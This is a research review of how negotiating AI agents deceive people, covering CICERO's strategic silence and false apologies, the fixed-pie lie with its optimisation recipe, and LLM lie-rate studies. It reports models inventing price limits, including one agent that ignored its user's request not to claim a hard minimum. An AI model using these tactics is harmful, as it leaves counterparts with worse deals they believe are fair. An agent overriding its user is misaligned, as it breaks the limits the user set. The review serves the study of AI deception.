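Human players could say when they were lying, but CICERO did not label its messages. Broken commitments are a poor substitute for those labels, because a promise may have matched CICERO's plan when it was sent, and a recipient who believed it then didn't miss a lie. The study doesn't report how many of CICERO's 53 apparent broken commitments the recipients had flagged.

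The closest evidence comes from 1,868 messages that people received in four of the games. Experts considered 12 of them to be lies, and the recipients flagged five of those. The recipients also flagged 284 of the other 1,856 messages, or 15%. Flagging at random at that rate would have caught about two of the 12 lies, which suggests the players' suspicions were better than guesswork. But the results don't separate CICERO's messages from other people's, so all five lies they caught could have come from people.

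The researchers already logged some of CICERO's planned moves to measure persuasion. Future studies could better measure whether players notice deception by logging the plan behind each message, finding the messages that were false when CICERO sent them, and checking how many of those the recipients had flagged.

### Silence and false excuses

Even a complete set of labels would miss deception by silence. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour. In it, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on CICERO, recalls that CICERO often stopped writing to people it was about to betray. He attributes the silence to a filter that removed strategically harmful messages. The candidate messages were honest about CICERO's plan, so the filter rejected them all.

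CICERO also went quiet before moves that would merely annoy an ally. On the next turn, it often apologised and said it hadn't seen the ally's message in time to change its orders. Zijlstra thinks it picked this up from human players, who often say the same thing after a silence. The ally often accepted the excuse and kept working with CICERO, which was by then in a much better position. The trick worked less well if CICERO repeated it with the same person.

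These players noticed the unwelcome move but not the deception, because they mistook a deliberate choice for an accident. A program that compares promises with orders would not flag the move, since CICERO had made no promise. Zijlstra gives no figures for how often this happened, so it isn't clear how much it matters. It does fit Peskov and colleagues' finding that people are bad at spotting false apologies. Players could label the apology itself as a lie, but would do so only if they doubted it.

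### Players lied more to CICERO than to each other

Players lied to CICERO between two and three times as often as they lied to other people. They admitted to 273 lies in 5,119 messages to CICERO (about 5.3%) and 45 lies in 2,276 messages to people (2.0%). *More Victories, Less Cooperation* instead divides both counts by the 7,395 messages that people sent in total, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. This makes the difference look sixfold, because people sent more than twice as many messages to CICERO as to each other. The study elsewhere gives 5,151 messages to CICERO, which barely changes the result.

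The researchers suggest that players expected CICERO not to hold grudges. USC Viterbi reports that people lied to it more once they recognised it as an AI. Either could be true, but the published figures include only who received each lie, not who the sender thought they were lying to. Players may also have lied to CICERO because it was usually winning, or been less embarrassed to admit lying to it. Experiments outside Diplomacy are better suited to testing why people lie to machines.

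The broken commitments don't show the same pattern. The program detected them in 1.2% of people's messages to CICERO and 1.5% of their messages to each other. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the two measures mostly pick out different messages. Experts checked 1,611 messages from people. The senders had called 75 of them lies and the experts called 16 lies, but both called only three of the same messages lies.

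In one exchange, a person playing England told Germany that they were holding London and marked the message as true, but then moved their army from London to Edinburgh. The player may have changed their mind, which is also how CICERO's developers defended its broken promises.

### Short games against a known bot

In the 2024 games, players had ten minutes per turn to talk to as many as six opponents, label every message and choose orders. The researchers suspect that inexperienced players were overwhelmed in the early turns, and suggest trying 15 minutes. Players with more time might catch more lies. Players in the all-human games had more time and did catch more, but the two sets of games differed in too many other ways to show that time was the reason.

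Telling players about the bot probably made them more suspicious, and asking them to judge every message may have had a similar effect, as Levine's theory predicts. CICERO's opponents in Meta's main test got no such warning or request, so they would probably have flagged fewer than 14.4% of its messages if asked afterwards.

There were also few games, and messages within a game are not independent. One very suspicious player could noticeably raise the number of false alarms, and one player who lied often could account for many of the 45 lies between people. The difference between 14.4% and 7.1% is based on more than a thousand flagged messages, so it is less fragile than the hit rate, which is based on five.

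CICERO is now an old and unusual system. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets general-purpose language models play Diplomacy without special training. The paper's 2025 version tracked the promises that each model made while playing France in eight games. Kimi-K2 broke the largest share of its promises and Gemini-2.5-Flash the smallest, with no clear relationship between a model's size and its reliability. The other players were also language models, so the results don't show whether people would have noticed.

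## How can a bargaining agent hide what it wants and leave people satisfied?

In Diplomacy, players discover a broken promise when the orders take effect. In bargaining, a person who believes a false account of what the other side wants can accept a poor deal, think it was fair, and never learn otherwise. Researchers at the University of Southern California worked out the mathematics of this deception in 2016, then built an agent that tried it on people. Their work came years before ChatGPT, but the deception doesn't depend on how an agent produces its sentences.

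### Dividing a basket of fruit

In multi-issue bargaining, negotiators settle several things at once, such as the salary, holidays and starting date for a job. In the simplest version, each side adds up the value of what it gets on each issue, and neither knows the other's values. Both sides can gain if each gives way on the issues it cares about less, whereas in haggling over price alone, one side's gain is the other's loss.

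*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) gives the example of a man and a woman dividing three apples and three oranges. He values each fruit at $5. She values each apple at $10 and the oranges at nothing. If both are honest, she can take two apples and leave him the rest, so that each gets fruit they value at $20. She could instead say that she likes all fruit equally, and propose to take the apples and leave him the oranges.

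| | He gets | She gets | What he thinks she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| She lies | $15 | $30 | $15 |

He now believes that the basket is worth $30 to each of them and that he has received exactly half. The lie costs him $5 and gains her $10. It is also safer than exaggerating a minimum price, which can drive a buyer away, because the split looks even to him.

This is the fixed-pie lie, and it works partly because people already half believe it. Psychologists have found that negotiators tend to assume the other side's interests are directly opposed to their own, an error called the fixed-pie bias. "People tend to believe we're fighting over the same things," Gratch says in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *These Machines Want to Make You a Deal*. By contrast, a car buyer who invents a better offer from another dealer is claiming a strong position, which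 Gratch and his co-authors note often leaves the other person feeling abused. The woman's lie is vulnerable too, because he could propose that he take the apples and she take the oranges.

### Choosing the most profitable lie

Gratch and his co-authors call the general problem the misrepresentation game. The agent has to learn the other person's preferences without revealing its own, then claim whatever false preferences make a profitable deal look fair. To simplify the problem, they assume that each side ranks *N* issues, with a unit of the top issue worth *N* points, a unit of the next worth *N* − 1, and so on down to 1.

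Let *a*ᵢ be the agent's true value for issue *i*, *b*ᵢ the person's value, and *c*ᵢ the value that the agent claims. The agent gets an amount *x*ᵢ of the issue and the person gets *y*ᵢ, out of a total of *L*ᵢ. For any set of claims, the deal that looks right to the person is the one that solves this problem:

maximise Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, subject to Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≤ Σ *b*ᵢ*y*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ + *y*ᵢ ≤ *L*ᵢ

The deal must first look fair, meaning that the agent gets no more than the person does, judged by the values the agent claims. Within that limit, it must also look efficient, with nothing useful wasted.

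The agent repeats this calculation for every ranking it could claim and picks the claim that leads to the deal with the highest true value, Σ *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. It is choosing by its true values among deals that look fair under the values it claims.

Such two-level problems are usually hard to solve, but this one has a simple answer in an important case, when there is the same amount of every issue to divide. A proof by Nguyen, which Gratch and colleagues report, shows that the agent then can't do better than to copy the other person's ranking (*c*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ).

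Copying the person's preferences works because anything the person barely wants then seems to be worth little to the agent too, so the agent can take a lot of it before its share appears to reach half. Suppose the two are dividing a pear, a banana and an apple. The agent's true values are 3, 2 and 1, and the person's are 1, 2 and 3. The agent claims to have the person's values, offers the apple and keeps the rest. To the person, this looks like 3 points each, but the agent really gets 5. If both had been honest, they could have cut the banana in half and had 4 points each.

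When an agent and a person bargain over five issues that they can divide freely and rank in exactly opposite orders, an honest deal with equal scores gives each side 10.5 points. If the agent tells the fixed-pie lie, pretending to have the same priorities as the person, it gets 12.75 points and the person gets 7.5.

Gratch and his co-authors checked all 14,400 combinations of rankings for five issues. When the agent and the person could divide each issue freely, lying always helped the agent unless the two really had the same priorities. The person always got 7.5 points, half of the pretend total of 15. When each issue was a single item that one side had to take whole, lying never hurt the agent, though it sometimes gained nothing. These results assume that the agent already knows the person's ranking and that the person believes whatever the agent says.

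### Finding out what the other person wants

An agent that lies about its preferences too early can trap itself. If it falsely claims to like apples best and then learns that the person dislikes them too, it has to accept the apples or admit that it lied. It should therefore ask about the person's preferences first, but people who reveal a preference usually expect to hear one in return.

The agent that Gratch and his co-authors designed asks the person to compare two items at a time. Three kinds of fruit can be ranked in six ways, and learning that the person prefers apples to bananas leaves three. The agent chooses its questions by a rule called minimax regret. Regret is how much the agent would lose by acting on a wrong guess about the person's ranking, and the rule picks questions that quickly shrink the largest possible loss. Once that loss is small enough, the agent can stop asking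 and make an offer.

After each answer, the agent claims to have the same preference. If the person prefers apples to oranges, the agent says it does too. This gives the person something in return and gradually builds up the false ranking.

The researchers ran simulations comparing the fixed-pie lie with a less blatant method, in which the agent revealed whatever would help the other side least. An agent asked about apples and oranges might reply that it likes bananas more than pears. This leaves it free to be honest later. The simulated opponent always told the truth and accepted only deals that looked fair. When the agent asked just a few questions, both methods earned more than honesty. The fixed-pie lie did best once the agent had asked enough to know the opponent's whole ranking. At some points in between, honesty earned the most, so an agent that lies before it knows enough can do worse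 than an honest one.

### Do people accept the deal?

Gratch and his co-authors also ran an online experiment in which 75 people read a scripted negotiation over a basket of fruit and imagined themselves as one of the negotiators. The opponent asked about their preferences and then made an offer. Every participant got the same offer, but the opponent had claimed to share their preferences, honestly stated different ones, or revealed nothing.

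| What the opponent revealed | Accepted the offer | Fairness (out of 5) | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, matching preferences | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| True preferences | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.04 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

People were more willing to accept the offer after the lie, and they thought it fairer. They were also more satisfied, but the differences in satisfaction could have been chance. Trust was about the same in all three groups, including the one with the honest opponent. The liar's claims fitted its offer, so participants had no particular reason to doubt them.

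The honest opponent in this experiment told participants enough to see that they could both do well, then asked for most of the benefit itself. It was reasonable to reject such an openly greedy demand. The experiment didn't test the obvious alternative to lying, an honest opponent who offered an equal share, so its results don't show that people prefer liars to honest negotiators.

The groups were also small, with about 25 people each, so the observed 30-point gap in acceptance between the lie and the truth could plausibly reflect a true gap of anywhere from under 10 points to over 50. Participants also couldn't question the opponent or propose a different split. The experiment therefore measured whether people accept a deal based on a lie they can't check, not how many would notice the lie in a real conversation.

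### From scripts to live negotiations

Nazari and Gratch (2016), in *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, looked for the same pattern in a large collection of face-to-face negotiations between people. They found that the model captured how dishonest negotiators won while seeming fair, even when nobody restricted what the two sides could say, and that deceptive negotiators gave off signals a program could in principle detect. This is good evidence that the trick works in unscripted negotiations, although the negotiators who used it were people, not software agents.

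To test agents against people, the group built IAGO (Interactive Arbitration Guide Online), a platform that Mell and Gratch (2017) describe in *Grumpy & Pinocchio*. A person bargains on a web page with a character that has a face. The two sides can exchange offers, display emotions, and choose from a menu of messages, such as a statement that they like one item more than another. The menu makes the agent's task much easier than an open conversation would, because the agent's designers know in advance everything the person might say. Either side can go back on an earlier understanding, and only the final agreement counts.

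In the demonstration game, the two sides had ten minutes to divide five units each of spices, bananas, gold and iron.

| Points per unit | Spices | Bananas | Gold | Iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If each side takes the two goods it values most, both score 35. An agent using the fixed-pie lie would claim to rank the goods as the person does, then ask for all the iron, all the gold and three shipments of bananas. By its claimed values, the agent would get 24 points and the person 26, so the offer would look slightly generous even though the agent would actually get 41.

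Mell and Gratch's four demonstration agents differed in how pleasant they were and how freely they revealed their preferences. The same year, Nazari, Lucas and Gratch (2017) ran the first live test of the fixed-pie lie in *Fixed-pie Lie in Action*, where an agent used it against people on IAGO. The agent won more points, and its opponents still saw it as fair and honest. Their impression of its honesty is this research's closest measure of whether they noticed the lie, and it suggests that most did not.

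In a second experiment, the researchers had agents push for more. The agents again gained a lot in the short term but left people dissatisfied, so appearing fair seems to protect an agent only up to a point. In the mathematical model, the agent can take no more than half of what the person thinks is there. Greed might therefore be risky, because an agent that takes more has to rely on the person accepting an openly unequal deal.

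*Pilot* (Chawla and Lucas, 2020) describes an IAGO agent that lied about something other than its preferences. The agent, also called Pilot, won a competition for agents that negotiate with people, playing three rounds in a row against each partner. It began by encouraging people to reveal their preferences, because people in earlier competitions had usually answered truthfully. It then made an ambitious offer and gave up the items it wanted least, one by one. Pilot answered honestly if someone asked about its preferences, but it didn't volunteer them.

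When someone asked Pilot about its BATNA, the score it would get if the talks failed, it lied by multiplying the true figure by 1.5. Both sides' BATNAs were worth 4 points in IAGO's demonstration game. In a game like that, Pilot would have claimed 6 and gained about one point from the lie if the two sides split the remaining gains evenly. Pilot's other tactics probably mattered more. It asked for favours after learning what people wanted, described the negotiation as a joint effort, and displayed anger at rejected offers in the final round, when it no longer had to preserve the relationship. Chawla and Lucas say that people kept a positive view of Pilot, but they don't report how often anyone asked about its BATNA or doubted the answer.

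Researchers still use IAGO, including in studies of people's own deception. *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* examines which manipulative tactics people endorse, and Jahan and Mell compare how people treat opponents described as human or as AI.

### An agent that learned to feign interest

The IAGO agents bluffed because their designers programmed them to. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reports similar behavior in an agent that nobody had programmed to deceive. The Facebook researchers collected 5,808 written negotiations between people. Each pair divided five to seven items, which were books, hats and balls. The whole set was worth 10 points to each person, but they valued the individual items differently. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

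An agent that learned only to imitate these conversations wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily. The researchers tried two ways to make it bargain harder. In one, they let it practise against a fixed copy of the imitating agent and trained it to favour messages that led to good scores. In the other, the agent drafted ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best average result.

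Both methods can favour deception. People were mostly honest in the training conversations, so an agent that imitates them will rarely write a misleading message, but an agent that picks messages by their expected score will write one whenever it predicts that it will score higher. Unlike CICERO, this agent exchanged messages in its practice games, so a false message could earn it points.

Lewis and his colleagues found many cases where the agent feigned interest in an item that was worthless to it, then "compromised" by giving it up. In their example, the items were four books, two hats and a ball, and the agent valued only the hats, at 5 points each. It first offered the person the ball in return for everything else. The person refused, saying the ball wasn't worth much. The agent then asked for just the hats, and the person agreed. The agent scored 10 and the person scored 6.

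People use this tactic too. Gratch and his co-authors cite experiments by O'Connor and Carnevale on negotiators who realise that both sides want the same outcome on some issue. These negotiators can pretend to oppose that outcome, then concede it in exchange for something else they want.

The agent never said that it liked books, so its messages in this example contain no false statement. But its opening demand suggested that it valued them, which may have made its second offer look like a concession. If the person had known that the agent cared only about hats, they could have held out for one and scored 8 points to the agent's 5. Still, the person may not have lost anything, because two honest negotiators trying to make the lower score as high as possible would have chosen the same deal, in which the lower score was 6 instead of 5.

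It isn't clear how much the agent was reasoning about the person's beliefs. An agent that always starts by asking for nearly everything will sometimes ask for things it doesn't need, without any such reasoning. This agent did more than follow a fixed habit, because it looked ahead and chose its messages based on how it expected the person to reply. But Lewis and his colleagues don't report how often it feigned interest, or compare cases where that helped with cases where it didn't.

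The agent's toughness came at a cost. The table gives the average scores in negotiations with people, counting each failure to agree as zero.

| Version of the agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Reached a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With practice | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With looking ahead | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Only the version with both methods outscored people, but it earned no more than the version that just imitated them. It beat its opponents mainly by making them worse off. Against the simulated partner, it had reached a deal 94% of the time and scored 8.3, but human partners often chose to walk away with nothing rather than give in to an opponent that kept rephrasing the same demand. They also got frustrated when it began a message by agreeing and then made a counteroffer. The agent had probably learned from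 the training conversations that people seldom keep arguing after a message that starts with agreement.

Lewis and colleagues told participants that they were negotiating with other people, and few seemed to realise that they were not. The study shows that an agent trained to maximise its score can learn to mislead people, and that being too demanding annoys them. It does not show how often people noticed the agent feigning interest, because nobody asked them.

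### What carries over to language models

The mathematics of the fixed-pie lie applies to any agent, and there is no reason to think that people have become less prone to the fixed-pie bias. Language models also remove the need for a menu of messages. A developer could divide the work as Meta did with CICERO, using a planning program to choose the false ranking and a language model to make it sound natural. But the person could then ask anything, including why the agent likes apples so much. A language model can make up a reason, though it might later contradict the details it invents.

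Current models seem to be better at learning what the other side wants than at exploiting it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about their partner's preferences in negotiations over several issues. The agents described those preferences accurately in their written reasoning from early on, but didn't reliably get better deals. The informed side often made concessions and got too little back. Opening offers influenced the final agreements more than either side's real priorities did. Such an agent has the information it needs for a fixed-pie lie but may not use it unless someone adds the planning.

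Researchers still use Lewis's game. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 play it against another program. Of the four tasks in the study, the game had the highest share of messages that a language-model judge called deceptive. It also had the lowest average for belief misalignment, which measures how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth. The scores varied a lot, so the low average may not mean much, but it fits the researchers' view that these models played too literally to keep up a deception over a whole negotiation. When told to deceive, most of them misled the listener far more. Those models are now old, and newer ones may keep up a deception without being told to.

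Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested eight more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on seven games. They compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could consult a simulated user during the talks. Agents with a user misbehaved towards the other side at roughly twice the rate, for example by threatening to go to buyers who didn't exist, and earned 13.7% more on average. But they gained almost nothing in Lewis's game or in a similar one about camping supplies, where doing well depends on finding good trades as well as bargaining hard.

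The misbehaviour was unrelated to how much the agents earned, so Pan and colleagues regard it as a failure rather than a tactic. That is reasonable for the total, which includes both invented rivals and plain mistakes about earlier offers. But some of the bluffs may still have raised earnings, since mistakes that earned nothing could have hidden the effect. Each agent bargained only against another copy of the same model, so the results can't show how people would have reacted.

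Models may lie more when they haggle over price alone than when they bargain over several issues. In *PieArena* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 50% with price alone and 23% with several issues. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models, most noticeably OpenAI's o4-mini, also lied, as Pilot had, making up claims about their BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement).

A model can also seem fair without stating any preference. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) includes a game in which two agents split a reward in proportion to the values they report. Claude Opus 4.7 played both sides. One copy's true value was 1 and the other's was 80, so honest reports would have given the first copy about 1% of the reward. The first copy noted that misreporting carried no penalty, then suggested that they aim for a "fair, balanced outcome" without revealing its own value. An equal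 split would have multiplied its share by 40. The message contained no lie, and many people would find the suggestion reasonable, which makes this approach hard to object to.

Apparently no one has yet run an equivalent of the 2017 live test of the fixed-pie lie with a current language model and human partners. Such a test should not rely on asking people how satisfied they are. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) found that, in a simulated hiring negotiation between people and language-model agents, making the agent more transparent raised the negotiation score when the stakes were low. Yet people gave the agent no credit for its openness, as in the fruit experiment. They gave lower ratings for truthfulness and for how well they had achieved their goals.

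Satisfaction can also rise for good reasons. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) gave pairs of human negotiators a language model as an "information fiduciary", a role that implies a duty to the people it serves. Among the 319 participants who reached an agreement and rated it, those with the model rated their satisfaction 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the deal was fairer. People who were satisfied because the model helped them would give much the same survey answers as people who were satisfied because they believed the fixed-pie lie. To tell them apart, researchers could ask people after the deal what they think the other side wanted, and compare the answers with the values in the agent's instructions.

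## How often do current language models misstate their limits when bargaining, and does it pay?

An agent can deceive much more simply than with the fixed-pie lie, by overstating the lowest price it will accept. Language models do this without any special planning software. How often they do it depends heavily on the model, the setting and how researchers count. There is little evidence that it gets them better deals. In most of the research, models bargain with each other, so the studies measure lying but not whether people notice it.

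### What counted as a lie

The most detailed comparison is *PieArena*, in which 13 models negotiated with each other in three scenarios adapted from business-school courses. In one, a homeowner and a contractor haggled over the price of a job. In another, a recruiter and a candidate negotiated the salary, start date, location and other terms of a job offer. In the third, an inventor licensed an invention to a firm for an upfront payment and a bonus if regulators approved it. Each side received private instructions on what the terms were worth to it and what it would get if the talks failed (its BATNA). The two sides then had up to six rounds of messages to reach a deal.

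GPT-5 read each transcript alongside both sides' instructions and listed the lies. It counted invented facts used as leverage, such as a boss who has refused to pay more, and false statements about a negotiator's own budget, limits or best alternative to a deal (BATNA). It also counted false claims about the rules, such as saying that signing bonuses have no cap. It didn't count vague complaints about a tight budget, extreme offers or arithmetic mistakes.

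*PieArena*'s lie rates cover more than misstated limits, and the paper doesn't break them down by type. Its rule on invented facts is also strict, because the judge treats anything missing from the instructions as untrue. If a model plays a contractor and its instructions don't mention costs, it counts as lying when it says the materials cost $400. A person in the same role might make up that detail to keep the conversation going. Some of these inventions are closer to talk that is indifferent to the truth than to lies in the traditional sense.

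The lie rate is the number of lies divided by the number of messages, and a message with two lies adds two to the count of lies. At a rate of 40%, a model that sent five messages in a negotiation would tell about two lies.

To check the judge, two people independently counted the lies in 96 transcripts. Their counts had a correlation of 0.64, so they disagreed fairly often. The researchers tried eight models as judges and chose GPT-5 because its counts correlated best with the average of the two people's counts, at 0.755. The correlation for Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.25.

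A high correlation shows that GPT-5 tended to find more lies where people did, but not that it found the right number. A judge that counted twice as many lies in every transcript would have the same correlation. When OpenAI's models judged other OpenAI models, they also counted about six more lies per 100 messages than the other judges' scores would predict. This difference might explain some of GPT-5.2's high rate, but it is much too small to explain the gap between GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.

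### Which models lied most

The table gives lies per 100 messages for six of the models.

| Model | All scenarios | Price only | Several issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 24 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 50 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 36 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 29 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 11 | 21 | 7 |

Twelve of the 13 models lied more when they haggled over price alone, although the difference was negligible for GPT-5.2. The rate rose most for o4-mini, from 6 to 47 lies per 100 messages. That model had also stood out in *LLM Rationalis?* for its invented BATNA claims.

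*PieArena* attributes the increase to the difficulty of checking claims about price. When price is the only term, most arguments are about costs, urgency or quotes from elsewhere, which the other side has to take on trust. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro lied half as often when price was the only term. The models also played only one price-only scenario, so the increase could partly reflect its contractor-and-homeowner setting.

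The strict rule on invented facts may also matter. A job offer gives negotiators many real terms to discuss, but when price is the only term, a model has to make up more of the reasons it gives.

A model's lie rate also depends on the software around it. In some games, the researchers added prompts that made each model keep private notes on the negotiation and plan its next move. With these prompts, Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 27 to 19 lies per 100 messages, while GPT-4.1's rose from 33 to 46. Companies have released newer versions of most of these models, so the ranking may no longer hold.

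### Did the lies bring a bigger share?

The researchers also tested whether the side that lied more got more of the surplus, the two sides' combined gain over having no deal. They analysed 3,270 deals over several issues, controlling for the scenario and the models playing. Telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with getting an extra 3.23 percentage points of the surplus.

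One extra lie per message is a very large difference. A more typical difference of one standard deviation, or 0.575 lies per message, was associated with an extra 1.86 percentage points of the surplus for the side that lied more, which would be $186 of a $10,000 surplus.

This link is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that the lies caused the gain. A model that bargains hard in a particular game will probably demand more and make up more reasons for its demands, and the demands alone could have won the extra share. On the other hand, a losing model might start to lie, which would hide some of the benefit of lying.

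More seriously, the analysis leaves out negotiations that failed. The main risk of bluffing is losing the deal, so an analysis of completed deals mostly captures bluffs that did the bluffer no harm. It also leaves out deals in which one side would have been better off walking away, and a lie may have worked best in some of those.

The regression didn't cover bargaining over price alone, where most of the models lied more. The averages for those games don't suggest that lying increased a model's share of the surplus. Without private notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied the most, at 50 lies per 100 messages, and got 42% of the surplus, while GPT-5 told 29 and got 63%. When the models kept private notes, GPT-5's lie rate fell to 13 but its share fell only to 60%, while GPT-4.1's lie rate rose from 38 to 62 and its share fell from 52% to 46%. Their opponents also kept notes, which may have affected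 these shares, and differences in skill between models could easily hide a small benefit from lying.

Lying did not seem to hurt a model's reputation either. GPT-5.2 rated how suitable each negotiator seemed for repeat business, without seeing anyone's private instructions. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest lie rate overall, got the third-best rating of the 13 models, while Grok 3 Mini, which lied least, got the worst. The rater was a model, so its scores don't show what people would notice. But a person who couldn't see the instructions would also have trouble spotting the lies, because a false minimum price looks just like a true one.

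### GPT-5 against business students

The researchers also had GPT-5 negotiate with students at the end of a business-school negotiation course. The students knew they were dealing with an AI. In the price game, each student tried to sell a small property to GPT-5, with a surplus of $200,000 to divide. In the 68 deals the researchers analysed, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the surplus on average, or about $120,600.

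In a job negotiation over several issues, GPT-5 got 46.2% of the surplus across 40 deals with students. The students had just had extra coaching for this kind of bargaining, and their small lead could have been due to chance.

*PieArena* gives no lie rate for the games with students and doesn't report asking them which of GPT-5's claims they believed, so GPT-5's success in bargaining over price may have had nothing to do with lying. It got 58% of the surplus without private notes and 62% with them, but the difference could be due to chance. In the games between models, the notes cut GPT-5's lying by more than half when it bargained over price. If the notes had the same effect with students, GPT-5 did at least as well when it lied less.

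The researchers have the transcripts and GPT-5's instructions, so they could run the same judge on these games. To find out whether students noticed the lies, they would need new games in which students estimate GPT-5's real limit before learning it.

### False price limits in newer models

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied honesty about price limits. They had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain with copies of themselves over groceries. In each round, the buyer and seller sent a message and an offer at the same time. If the buyer offered at least as much as the seller asked, the sale went through midway between the two prices. Depending on the game, both sides, only one side or neither knew the other's limit.

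In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 was selling a loaf of bread and would have accepted $1.32, while the buyer would have paid up to $2.64. The seller claimed that $1.50 barely covered its flour and time, and later said that it couldn't go below $2.30. In its private note for that round, it didn't mention a limit of $2.30 and wrote only that the offer would signal that a deal was close. The buyer paid $2.30, which gave the seller about three-quarters of the surplus.

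In another game, GPT-5.2 sold bananas for $1.55 even after telling the buyer its real minimum, $1.20. The buyer's limit was $2.00, so GPT-5.2 got 44% of the $0.80 surplus.

A model judge rated honesty from 0, for an outright lie about the price limit, to 4, for helping the other side even to one's own disadvantage. A score of 1 meant misleading the other side without technically lying. Every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when playing the only side that knew both limits. In a typical case, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price.

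Outright lies were less common, though how much less depends on the judge. When GPT-5.2 judged the two Claude models and itself, it gave a score of 0 in 4% to 7% of negotiations. GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, did so in 10% to 25%. One of the researchers scored 20 negotiations by hand and was stricter on average than either model. These percentages are shares of negotiations and cover only lies about price limits, so they can't be compared directly with the number of lies per message in *PieArena*.

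With all five models, the side that knew both limits did worse than the side that didn't know the other's limit, which got between 58% and 70% of the surplus. If misleading the other side were profitable, the better-informed side should have had a large advantage. The less-informed side usually began by asking for more than the other side could accept, and the better-informed side gave way too easily.

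Miceli-Barone and colleagues also ran games in which GPT-5.2 could make offers but not send messages. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers controlled whether the agents could talk. Sellers who knew the buyer's limit got about 32% of the surplus when both sides could send messages and just over 40% when neither could. For buyers who knew the seller's limit, removing messages made no clear difference. This suggests that misleading messages gained the better-informed side little, but the experiment also removed honest messages, and it did so for both sides, so it can't isolate the effect of a lie.

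### Training an agent to make money

Companies might train their negotiating agents on profit, much as Lewis and colleagues trained theirs in 2017. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding it only for its share of the surplus. It then got much better prices against an untrained copy, and its honesty scores fell. With one training method, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers who agreed lost money on average.

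It isn't clear that dishonesty produced these gains. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $6.17 for a bag of salt. The trained seller asked for $7.00 while saying it wanted a fair price for both sides, and they settled on $6.50. The judge gave the seller a score of 0, although the seller didn't mention its limit in its opening message. Some of the fall in honesty scores may therefore reflect greedy offers rather than false statements.

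Removing the messages had mixed effects. Without messages, the seller that had overcharged buyers still got high prices but made far fewer sales. When the buyer knew the seller's limit, the share of negotiations that ended in a sale fell from 63% to 2.5%. Trained buyers had been paying less than the midpoint when the seller didn't know their limit. Without messages, that discount shrank from 22% of the surplus to 1% with one training method but stayed at 15% with the other. Messages can help a trained agent a lot, but politeness may contribute as much as deception.

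Instructions to be honest may not help much. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), models acted as merchants in a simulated marketplace and often made false claims about their products. The researchers tested six honesty instructions, including a polite request, a strict order and an ethical appeal. When the merchants were under pressure to win, 43% to 93% of their claims were false with such an instruction, compared with 82% to 99% without one.

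Only a warning that described the penalty to the merchant's reputation substantially reduced lying, and only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that some models lie less when the prompt makes the penalty for lying clear. However, the models were older, and the lies were about products, which a buyer can eventually check, unlike a seller's lowest price.

### Agents that consult a user

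In practice, a bargaining agent will often work for someone it can ask for instructions. When Pan and colleagues gave agents a user to consult, the agents earned more and misbehaved more, but a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played all the users.

Agents bluffed about their limits, presenting a flexible preference as a fixed one, in 2.9% of runs without a simulated user and 17.4% of runs with one. In one run, the user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent then told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. Part of the increase may have come from how the users described their preferences. Agents without a user got the preferences as written instructions, which may have contained fewer flexible targets to exaggerate. Agents with a user also made more offers, 5.0 on average instead of 2.9, which gave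 them more chances to bluff.

The bluff had almost no correlation with earnings (typically 0.08). Other misbehaviour towards the opposing side rose from 2.6% of runs to 5.5%. This figure is lower than the lie rates in *PieArena*, but it measures different things: false statements about the negotiation so far, made-up urgency, and promises about terms that weren't up for discussion. It has no category for lying about one's own lowest price.

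Pan and colleagues also tested a user who answered every question with a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you". The extra earnings disappeared, but agents still misbehaved towards the other side in 3.7% of runs. Useful instructions from the user seem to have produced the extra earnings, while some of the misbehaviour came from merely having a user to talk to.

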